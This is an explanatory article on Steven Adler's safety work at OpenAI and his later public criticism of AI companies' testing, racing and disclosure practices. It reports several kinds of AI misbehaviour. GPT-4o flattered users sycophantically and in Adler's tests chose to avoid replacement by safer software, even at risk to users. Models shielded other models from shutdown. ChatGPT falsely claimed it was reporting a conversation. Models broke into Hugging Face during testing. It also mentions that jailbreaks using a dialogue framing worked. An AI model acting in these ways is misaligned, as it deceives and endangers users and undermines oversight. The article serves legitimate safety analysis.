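# Steven Adler: leaving OpenAI and criticising AI safety practice from outside

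## Adler's work at OpenAI and his departure

Steven Adler is an AI researcher who worked on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from December 2020 to November 2024. He came from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. *Steven Adler*, a short biography on the website of the research training programme MATS, lists him as the nonprofit's former chief of staff. Before working there, he was a management consultant. Since leaving OpenAI he has criticised AI companies' safety practices in the press and in a newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, and in 2026 he co-founded a standards organisation, Guidelight AI Standards.

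OpenAI is a frontier AI company, or lab, one of the few that train the most capable AI models, along with Google and Anthropic. Its stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Companies define the term differently, and OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers and users intend. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

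Most of the public record of Adler's four years at OpenAI comes from Adler himself, mainly from *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a long interview he gave host Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in spring 2025. OpenAI's published papers support parts of his account. He divided his time at the company into four chapters: product safety, the deployment of GPT-4, dangerous capability evaluations and AGI readiness.

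### Product safety

Adler joined OpenAI a few months after it began letting outside developers build on GPT-3, its language model at the time. The company had about 180 staff, about 30 of them on the applied team. Within a week or so, his manager, Mira Murati, called to tell him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic. Adler heard secondhand that they didn't object to selling AI as such but thought OpenAI had done it too early. He later said that if they had stayed, his job might have been largely diplomacy between the two camps.

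He managed the company's product safety processes, which meant deciding which uses of the models to allow, writing the rules, detecting breaches and deciding how to respond. When he joined, OpenAI had no content policy, only terms of service that banned obvious abuses such as illegal surveillance. It also had a content filter, which Adler found very inaccurate. The filter gave each text a confidence score and flagged those that scored above a threshold. He experimented with the thresholds and found that just changing them improved compliance with the rules and made the product easier for customers to use.

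The material the filter had to catch included sexual fantasies, some of them involving children. In a *New York Times* essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, Adler recalled that his team discovered these in spring 2021 in a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game. Players had started some of them, and the AI the rest.

He went on to work on a new filter and then on the Moderation API, which developers can use to check text for unwanted content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022), on which Adler is one of eight authors, describes how the team built the system behind it. The main difficulty was that the worst material is rare. In a sample of real user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats, so people labelling random text would hardly ever see an example to train the model on.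 The team therefore had the current version of the model score a large batch of real traffic. They sent labellers some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. For rare categories, this captured up to 22 times as much undesired text as random sampling.

The same paper reports that earlier versions of the model classed the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, the team wrote templates for insulting sentences and filled in the subject with either a group of people or a random object, such as a blanket, so that the model had to learn that neither the insult nor the group was enough on its own to make a sentence hateful. After they added 69,000 such examples, the model's average score on hateful content, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. This was a real improvement, but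 the model was still far from reliable enough to filter content without supervision.

### The GPT-4 deployment

Adler next led the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before the model finished training until the first approvals for limited outside use. He did not run the full launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits him as "Early stage program management lead", which fits this account, and also lists him among those who worked on model safety and adversarial testing.

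Staff first saw GPT-4 as a base model, which only continues whatever text it receives and is hard to direct. Some wondered whether making models larger had stopped improving them. Adler was "blown away" when he saw a later version trained to follow instructions. He said he was also vaguely frightened, less by GPT-4 itself than by where the trend was leading.

By Adler's account, people at OpenAI disagreed about the risks of launching GPT-4. One group cared about whether people could use it to do harm, which more testing could help to answer. The other worried that the launch would set off a race among AI companies, however thoroughly the model was tested. To quantify this second risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests. It asked them how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect what it called acceleration risk, meaning racing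 that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

OpenAI wrote that it had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this concern. But it released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it began preparing the deployment, which was too soon to have included a further six months. OpenAI also called its forecasting method experimental and doubted that a quiet launch achieves much once the public can easily use a new capability. Adler says "we" commissioned the panel, but the report's credits list four of his colleagues for the acceleration forecasting, so he is better described as a witness to that exercise than as its author.

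Labenz, one of the outside testers of early GPT-4, told Adler that a version meant to refuse dangerous requests would answer one if the tester wrote it as a dialogue between a human and an AI. Adler agreed that the refusals were "very brittle" at that stage. OpenAI reported that the launched model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but acknowledged that users could still get around its safeguards. Adler complained that outsiders cannot tell whether a company foresaw a given failure and accepted it or missed it. He wants companies to publish beforehand how robust they think their safeguards are.

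### Dangerous capability evaluations

OpenAI had relied on an outside nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, for one of the most serious tests of GPT-4, which checked whether early versions could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". The versions it tested could not do so, but the center never had the final model and could not train the earlier ones for the task.

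After GPT-4, Adler wanted to work on longer-term questions and joined OpenAI's governance team under Jade Leung, who later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. On the governance team, he and Rosie Campbell led the company's work on dangerous capability evaluations. They also built tests of whether models could do useful AI research. This work was meant to let OpenAI base decisions about release and safeguards on measurements instead of "reasoning on vibes", as it had been doing.

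At the time, most tests of language models were multiple-choice questions that a program marked by looking for an exact match. Adler thought people used this format because it was easy to build, and that it had become too simple for capable models. His team made interactive tests with several steps. In one, called function deduction, the model must work out a hidden mathematical rule by making guesses. A program can check the final answer even if nobody can follow the model's strategy.

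The team's more lasting idea was the "solver", which separates the model's strategy for a task from the test itself. A test consists of a task, a standard of good performance and a way of judging whether the model met it. The strategy may involve giving the model worked examples, space for rough notes or software tools. Test designers of the period often wrote one particular strategy into the test. With a solver, a tester can change the strategy, or swap in another company's model, without changing the task.

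This matters for safety because a model can fail a test for a trivial reason. GPT-3.5 and sometimes GPT-4 failed Adler's tests because they misplaced brackets in JSON, a standard data format. A tester might conclude that the model lacked a dangerous ability, even though it would show that ability if someone added a simple tool to fix the brackets. Adler said that companies rarely publish enough about these set-ups for outsiders to judge how much they affected the results. He compared this to carmakers each building their own crash-test dummies and reporting results under different conditions.

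According to MATS, his team released many of its evaluations as open-source software. Adler considers the work a success because the governance team largely achieved its goal of making such testing normal. He also thinks it falls short, because a test only shows that a model has become dangerous, and he saw no good plan in place for what a company should do next.

### AGI readiness and personhood credentials

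The governance team later regrouped as the AGI Readiness team under the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It studied what it would take for OpenAI, or anyone else, to be ready for AGI if somebody built it. One project tried to define different levels of AGI, because people arguing about when it would arrive often meant different things by the term.

Adler's main project was on how internet users can prove they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues for tools that let people do this without giving up their privacy. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Adler is the first of the paper's 32 authors, who came from Microsoft, Oxford, MIT and some twenty other organisations.

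In the interview, Adler gave the example of a passport with a chip containing data the government has already signed. A third party can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement true without revealing anything else, to confirm that someone holds a valid passport without learning whose it is. The holder can then show the resulting credential to a website. An AI agent could carry a signed delegation from the holder, so that a website would know a human had authorized it.

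Without such credentials, he thinks, people will have to keep solving puzzles that AI can already solve, or film themselves to prove they exist. World, a project backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, already issues credentials of this kind after scanning people's eyes, and attaches a cryptocurrency to them. Adler welcomed the experiment but wanted many issuers, including governments, so that nobody has to trust a single one. He acknowledged drawbacks. If five issuers each give a person one credential, that person can run five fake accounts. And an issuer that can replace a lost credential has to keep some record linking it to its owner, which reduces the privacy the scheme is meant to provide.

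### A changing company

When Adler interviewed at OpenAI, people asked him which parts of its charter he agreed and disagreed with. The charter commits the company, which a nonprofit controlled, to making AGI benefit everyone. During his induction he heard that OpenAI was not just a research lab but also a product company. About halfway through his time there, a speaker opened a safety off-site by saying that OpenAI was not just a product company but also a research lab. This struck Adler, and he counted how many people in the room had joined before the company had a commercial business. About four of the 60 or 70 had, and he was not one of them.

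One room is a small sample, and fast growth alone would produce much the same result, since OpenAI had about 1,700 employees by October 2024. Adler called the turnover understandable, but said that most of the people working on safety had never worked at OpenAI when products were an afterthought, a way to raise money for the mission.

He also said that access to information inside OpenAI had narrowed. The first controls were crude because the company had no means of making finer ones, and he credited it with improving them. Even so, on the AGI Readiness team, whose job was to prepare for more powerful systems, he sometimes could not tell which models were coming or what they would be able to do. Staff had also lost the ability to raise concerns with colleagues anonymously. He concluded that if no one inside a lab objects to something, the most likely reason is that few of them know about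 it. This is one man's recollection, and by then he had joined other former employees in a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control. But Fortune (2024) reported a related complaint from Brundage, who said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish.

### The departure and the January posts

Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he would leave OpenAI that Friday. The company disbanded the AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other teams. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI fully supported Brundage's decision. Adler left in mid-November and said nothing publicly for ten weeks.

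Adler announced his departure in a series of posts on X on Monday 27 January 2025. News that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, might have matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost had just alarmed US investors, and Altman responded that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Nolan (2025) reported both Adler's departure and the reaction to DeepSeek in the *Fortune* article *Another OpenAI researcher quits*.

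Adler wrote that his time at OpenAI had been "a wild ride with lots of chapters" and that he would miss many parts of it. He also said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", and that when he thought about raising a family or saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would get that far. He called an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and said no lab had solved alignment.

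Much of the press linked Adler's departure to his concerns about AI. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, gave the rapid growth of AI as his reason. Cuthbertson (2025), in *OpenAI employee 'terrified' of AI pace quits ChatGPT creator*, wrote in *The Independent* that he had stepped down "amid concerns" about where AI was going. Cuthbertson also dated his start at OpenAI to March 2022, but Adler was already leading product safety there in spring 2021, and his forum profile, under the name sjadler, gives 2020. A writer for the technology site BGR, in *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*, suggested that he might have seen AGI research inside OpenAI, but admitted this was speculation. Adler's account of how little his team could see of upcoming models makes it less likely.

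In the posts that these outlets quoted, Adler said that he had left and that he was afraid, but not that he left because he was afraid. It is natural to infer this, since he said both in the same thread, and the inference may well be right. But the end of his team explains the timing at least as well, and a colleague who had also worked on the evaluations gave it as a reason for leaving around the same time. Adler had felt some of this fear since he first tried GPT-4 in 2022, and he had stayed for two more years.

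## The argument that racing makes AI less safe

In his posts of January 2025, Adler argued that no lab has solved alignment, and that the faster the labs race, the less likely it is that anyone will solve it in time. Even if one lab slows down to be careful, others can cut corners to catch up, and this pushes all of them to go faster. He called the result "a really bad equilibrium", meaning a situation that is bad for everyone but that nobody can improve by changing course alone. Nolan reported that Adler hoped labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

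Later events support the claim that no lab has solved alignment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing them for safety. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the models acted autonomously. This would be unlikely to happen at a company that could reliably hold its models to the goals it intended.

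The link between speed and danger is harder to establish, though it is strongest for testing. OpenAI used to allow months for safety tests but by April 2025 gave testers only days, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Shorter tests could miss dangers like some of GPT-4's, which testers found only two months into testing, according to the same *Financial Times* story as reproduced by Goldbach (2025).

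Solving alignment is a separate research problem from finding dangers, however, and competition may encourage some of the research. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that companies in a hurry to release models also have a strong reason to develop better ways of aligning them. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less so for a model that behaves well in ordinary use and badly in rare, high-stakes situations, since no customer will complain until it is too late. Slowing down helps alignment only if someone uses the extra months to work on it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Adler's claim about speed is therefore well supported for testing and a reasonable guess for research.

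While working at OpenAI, Adler saw how one lab's decisions influenced another's. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer decided to allow some use of its model without a guardrail, OpenAI took this into account in deciding whether to allow it too, reasoning that the extra harm would be small because a competitor was already doing it. If every company reasons this way, standards keep falling, even though no single decision looks reckless. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), a podcast interview with the law fellow Kevin Frazier, he added that labs believe they will lose their influence over how AI turns out if they lose their place at the frontier. This belief gives even the people who care most about safety a reason to keep up.

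Adler wished companies would admit they were trapped in the race, but expected most wouldn't. He was too pessimistic about this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 lab leaders were saying openly that they couldn't safely slow down alone. That supports his account, though it is also a convenient claim for a company that keeps racing.

### A two-lab illustration

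A small example from game theory shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two labs each choose whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The table gives one lab's payoffs, which are invented for illustration, and the other lab faces the same choices.

| | Rival tests carefully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab tests carefully** | 3 | 1 |
| **Lab rushes** | 4 | 2 |

A lab that rushes gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. Rushing is better either way, so both labs rush and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

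Now suppose that a regulator fines a lab 2 if it catches the lab rushing. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the fine costs a rushing lab 2*p* on average. The lab still gains 1 by rushing, so it does better by taking care only if 2*p* is greater than 1, which means the regulator must catch rushing more than half the time. Doubling the fine to 4 would lower the necessary chance to just over a quarter, but no fine deters rushing if the regulator never checks.

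Another option is to reduce what a lab stands to gain by rushing alone. Adler told Frazier that the US and China could agree to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons because neither had much to gain by breaking the agreement, and he wondered how to make other questions more like that one. In the example, if a lab that rushed alone got 2.5 instead of 4, a lab that trusted its rival to be careful would do best by being careful too. But a lab that expected its rival to rush would still rush, so each would need a way to check on the other.

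Real labs also face the choice repeatedly, so they can respond to a rival's carelessness the next time. And the example assumes that a lab profits from releasing a rushed model, which will not be true if the model is bad enough.

### Race to the top

Anthropic popularised a more hopeful view, that competition can raise safety standards. A careful company that leads the market shows that caution and commercial success are compatible. If customers prefer its models and researchers prefer to work there, its rivals have a reason to copy it. Regulators can also require a practice more easily once a company already follows it.

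There is some evidence for this. In September 2023 companies began to publish policies for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had done so. The count doesn't isolate the effect of competition, though, because governments were also applying pressure at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised such policies.

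In *Don't rely on a race to the top* (30 April 2025), Adler accepts that competition improves some things, such as reliability, because companies hurry to fix unreliable models when customers get upset. But he argues that competition doesn't solve the "adoption problem" of getting every relevant developer to behave safely enough. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, which Adler considers slow for a race.

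Adler gave The Cognitive Revolution another reason, which seems to me the better one. A company that was losing badly would drop out of a healthy race to the top, but in AI nothing stops it from taking bigger and bigger gambles to catch up. The more important it thinks winning is, the more desperate it should become. The worst company's practices could then deteriorate even as the best company's improved, and the worst company matters most when one careless developer can impose a risk on everyone.

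Adler wants to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices for everyone. This puts him closer to Anthropic than the title of his essay suggests. He acknowledges that, as far as he knows, the company has never claimed that a race to the top is sufficient. Anthropic has itself proposed a legal minimum requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks, summarise their tests when they release a model and certify that they comply, though these rules would cover disclosure more than safety. In 2026 Anthropic went further and proposed a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

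### A minimum testing period

Two weeks before that essay, Adler had proposed requiring every company that trains frontier models to spend at least a fixed time testing each new leading model for safety. The rule would remove the option of rushing in the example, so a company could take that time without worrying that a less careful rival would get ahead.

He called the idea "far from a panacea" and did not give The Cognitive Revolution a number. He later suggested to Frazier a norm of at least a few weeks, because some tests take that long to run. Practice has varied a good deal. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that Google gave outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro "a number of weeks" in 2024. In 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary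 experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

A company could test poorly for four weeks and still comply with a four-week rule. Adler therefore suggested that the minimum requirements might also cover how many people do the testing, how much computing power they get, which dangers they look for and how they look for them.

His own main worry was that the rule would keep new models from the public while the company went on using them internally for sensitive work. This could be the most dangerous period, because a company's engineers use new models to write code, possibly including the security code meant to contain those same models. A model with the wrong goals might escape before any customer has seen it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research report that Adler mentioned, recommends testing models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers don't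 share, before internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) likewise recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used inside the company.

Adler answered that a company would have to run the safety tests after it has a new leading model and before it uses that model for anything other than testing. Although this addresses the worry in principle, it makes the rule much harder to enforce, because outsiders can see a public release but generally cannot see what engineers do with an unreleased model. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during testing, so some of the danger would remain even if companies followed the rule strictly.

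*Beware delaying public deployment* objects to delays more generally. It argues that a large gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases makes it harder for society to understand what AI can do and react to it. By the time a company considers releasing a model capable of taking over, it may be too late to intervene. This is a strong objection to a rule that delays only public release, but a weaker one to Adler's version, because the company would also have to wait to use the model itself.

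### SB 1047

A law can also leave testing decisions to companies and make them pay if they decide badly. Adler thought California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was an important attempt to do this. Companies training very large and expensive models would have had to put a safety and security plan on record. If a model caused a catastrophe and its developer had acted unreasonably, for instance by ignoring its own plan, a court could have held the company liable.

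Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they and industry groups argued that it would hamper innovation by regulating how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them. OpenAI also said that national security risks, such as the spread of biological and nuclear weapons, were a matter for the federal government. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation that kept the US in the lead. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the company was also concerned that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

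Adler was still at OpenAI then, and later said he had been "really disappointed". He did not believe the company would have supported a federal version of the same bill. The argument for federal rules is still serious, because the risks cross state lines and fifty different sets of rules would be a burden. OpenAI (2025) made this argument to Newsom again in August 2025, adding that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from inconsistent burdens on American companies.

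In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules on itself and its competitors. These include common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and monitoring for misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. On paper this asks for more than SB 1047 did, which counts against Adler's reading, although it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have supported in 2024. There is also reason to be cautious about the request, because OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as New York assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out on X, according to Axios. The Institute for Security and Technology also found that an earlier OpenAI proposal specified how it would override state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements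 and assessors on which everything else would depend.

### Racing against China

When OpenAI appeals to competition with China, it raises the most common objection to Adler's argument, that if the US slows down, China will win. His main reply is his May 2025 essay *Contain and verify*. On the AGI Readiness team, he had thought constantly about what would happen after the US reached AGI first, even if it did so safely.

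Adler argues that the competition isn't really a race, because it doesn't end when someone crosses a line. If China later built an AI that could disrupt American control of nuclear weapons even a small percentage of the time, having a better AI would not help the US much. The US would need containment, which means stopping China from ever reaching certain capabilities. It would also need China to yield verifiably, so that it could be confident China had stopped trying. China has the same interest in containing the US. Adler concludes that what the US would need to win is largely what both countries would need to agree not to race, above all a way to confirm that the other side isn't building AGI.

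A lead may also be hard to keep. Adler told Frazier that none of the frontier companies believed it could stop a determined Chinese government from stealing its models. An American company that rushes to build a powerful model may end up supplying it to China.

Frazier put a harder version of the objection to Adler, suggesting that China might gladly agree to stop pursuing AGI and then win by spreading its cheaper, openly available models around the world. Adler replied that this assumed the US would otherwise have won, whereas building AI smarter than any human is very risky even without an adversary. That is a fair answer about AGI, but it doesn't address the spread of Chinese models, which could give China influence regardless of what happens with the most advanced AI.

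"Contain and verify" is weak in practice because the means of verification barely exist. Adler himself called methods for confirming that a country isn't developing AGI "very understudied". One reader of the essay could think of no reason why China would agree to yield, and the discussion turned to a milder version, in which each country gives up building powerful AI alone but may take part in an international project. More than a year later, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still listed verification technology as something to develop. It also recommended extending the American lead, to allow more time for managing risks and give the US more leverage. This is compatible with Adler's view. He told Frazier that staying ahead of China was a reasonable goal, but he disputes that being ahead is enough.

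### Holding back, alone or by law

A lab may gain by withholding a model that it knows to be faulty, because a deceptive model is a worse product and, after the Hugging Face break-in, another incident could be expensive. This weakens the strongest form of Adler's argument, which implies that no lab will hold back on its own. It is less clear whether a lab would withhold a model for a year if it only suspected a problem and a rival was about to overtake it.

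A company that holds back a release could still keep building stronger models and using them internally. Adler had this worry about his own proposal.

Many employees of AI companies seem to want help from outside. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described an open letter from the summer of 2026 that called for preparations to slow frontier development if necessary. More than 1,300 AI company employees had signed the letter, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

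The law now requires some testing, mostly in Europe. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, comes close to setting a minimum testing period by describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks, as miclchen notes. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

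No federal law in the US requires companies to test a frontier model before releasing it. The White House has a framework for voluntary testing, and Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, criticised the government's decision to keep the updated version secret. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. The law doesn't say which tests they must run or for how long.

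A fine of 3% of turnover would be enormous for a large company, but as in the two-lab example, its effect depends on the chance of getting caught. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that laws of this kind still largely leave it to the companies to decide what their safety frameworks contain and to do the checking.

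## Checking companies' safety claims against evidence

If companies do most of the checking themselves, outsiders need a way to tell whether they did it well. Adler has repeatedly argued that a company should publish evidence others can check when it says its model is safe, and should say so openly when it drops a safety commitment. He has also tested OpenAI's models since leaving.

In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warned that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them. When disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses which numbers to release, so an analysis may mislead even if every number in it is correct.

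### The promise to test fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular task. It matters for safety tests because a general-purpose model may do badly at a task such as designing a pathogen only because nobody has trained it to do well. Someone who stole the model could do that training.

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Adler argued that companies that skip this testing underestimate the risks. Only OpenAI had committed to it. In its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy on severe risks, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. Adler called this vision "truly laudable and great", but he could not tell from OpenAI's published reports whether it was following through.

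His evidence was mostly that results were missing from those reports. According to the *Financial Times* story that Goldbach reproduced, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o managed one biological task only after fine-tuning, but it had published no comparable results for its newer models o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI may have run the tests, but nobody outside the company could confirm that it had. The GPT-4o result suggests that testing a fine-tuned version can change the conclusion about what a model can do.

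OpenAI told the newspaper that there was no agreed way to run fine-tuning tests, that its methods were the best it could manage and that its reports were transparent about them. This reply doesn't address whether OpenAI had kept its promise, though it is a reasonable defence of the methods, since such tests need specialists, purpose-made data and a lot of computing power.

One reader of Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist on release day, because people keep building better tools around it. Adler largely agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

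In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework and stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions, except for models whose weights it planned to release. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can fine-tune it. Adler noticed that OpenAI's own list of changes left this one out. He objected more to OpenAI making the change quietly than to the change itself.

The new rule makes some sense, because customers can't freely retrain a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but it gives less protection if someone steals the model. That August, OpenAI also showed that the tests were feasible. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published the results.

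### Is ChatGPT still sycophantic?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Fortune (2025) noted that it can reinforce mistaken beliefs about health or money. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

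OpenAI also admitted that none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asked what such a test would have shown and whether the withdrawal had solved the problem. He ran sycophancy tests himself and published the results on 8 May. He called them "extremely weird" and concluded that we are "a long way from making AI behave".

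In a simple test of this kind, a tester asks a model the same question many times, sometimes including the user's opinion. Suppose the model picks option A half the time when the user expresses no view. If it picks A 90% of the time for users who say they like A, it is sycophantic, and if it picks A only 10% of the time for those users, it is contrarian. Both are faults, because the answer still depends on the user's preference. A developer that measured only how often the model agreed with users would mistake the contrarian model for a success.

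Tests like this are cheap, and an outsider can run them on a public model, which makes OpenAI's failure to have one harder to excuse. But they cover only a narrow part of the problem, because a model can give balanced answers to short questions and still flatter someone over a conversation lasting weeks.

### The shutdown experiment

In June 2025 Adler published a second experiment, *Would ChatGPT risk your life to avoid getting shut down?* He told GPT-4o to act as software that someone's safety depended on, then told it that a safer replacement was available. He gave it the choice of letting the new software take over or only pretending to. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* listed scenarios involving scuba divers, people with diabetes, an autopilot and soldiers on a battlefield.

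GPT-4o chose not to replace itself up to 72% of the time in some scenarios and as little as 18% of the time in others, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios* (2025). Adler didn't find the same behaviour in o3, a more advanced OpenAI model trained to reason about the company's safety rules before answering.

The gap between 18% and 72% is a reason for caution, because a model with a stable tendency to preserve itself should not behave so differently depending on how the tester describes the situation. Adler also gave the model two written options to choose from, one of which was a deception it might never have produced unprompted. No real software was at stake, and TechCrunch reported that the model could identify the tests as tests nearly every time. It may have been completing a familiar story about a machine that resists being shut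 down. In a different shutdown experiment, the resistance disappeared when researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task.

Even so, the role-play resembles how businesses use the model. A business building a diving assistant on GPT-4o would also start by giving the model a written description of its role and purpose. A dangerous answer in that role would put the user at risk whether or not the model had any desires. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4o was unreliable in a safety-critical role, but weak evidence that it had a drive to preserve itself.

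Adler leans towards the second reading as a forecast. He told the *Guardian* that he would "expect models to have a 'survival drive' by default" unless developers try very hard to prevent it (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say*, 2025). He reasons that a model has to keep running to achieve almost any goal.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so his percentages describe a model that most people no longer use. Newer models have shown related behaviour. In a University of California study covered by Fortune (2026), models acted to protect other models from being shut down, and did so more often when they had information that other models existed. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the human instinct to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation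 requires self-preservation, so a single "survival drive" seems too simple an explanation.

### A three-week conversation

Adler's work on what he calls chatbot psychosis examines real conversations. In May 2025 a Canadian man, Allan Brooks, talked to ChatGPT for three weeks and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could bring down the internet. He later told his story to the *New York Times*. Adler obtained the full transcript, which was longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, and published his analysis in October as *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

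OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already built and released automatic classifiers that label chatbot messages for signs of emotionally unhealthy conversation. Adler ran them on a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages to Brooks. The classifiers labelled more than 85% of the messages as showing unwavering agreement with him and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

Two hundred messages are enough to describe one conversation fairly well. But Brooks's case became known because it went so badly, and the percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for ordinary conversations, in which ChatGPT may also agree with people most of the time. The exercise does show that OpenAI had helped make a tool that could have flagged this conversation while it was going on.

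When Brooks realised that something was wrong, ChatGPT told him that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Adler recommended that chatbots answer honestly about their own abilities, and that companies give their support teams more resources and encourage users to start new chats more often. OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

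### The "erotica" essay

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" around ChatGPT and would relax its restrictions. Verified adults would be able to use it for erotica from December. Adler replied two weeks later in the *New York Times* with *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica.'*, the essay that DT Next reprinted.

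Adler began with his team's 2021 findings about the role-playing game, which led OpenAI to ban erotic uses of its models. He wrote that nobody at OpenAI wanted to be the morality police, but that the company had no good way to measure or manage erotic use. He does not oppose erotica for adults in principle, but in 2025 he was concerned about users who were already emotionally dependent on a chatbot. He wanted to know what had changed since OpenAI last judged itself unready to allow erotic use.

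The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. OpenAI also said that its latest update had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

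Adler welcomed the figures but complained that OpenAI had given nothing to compare them with. Altman had claimed an improvement, which one week's rate can't show. Adler asked the company to prove it by releasing earlier figures, and then to report regularly, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of harm.

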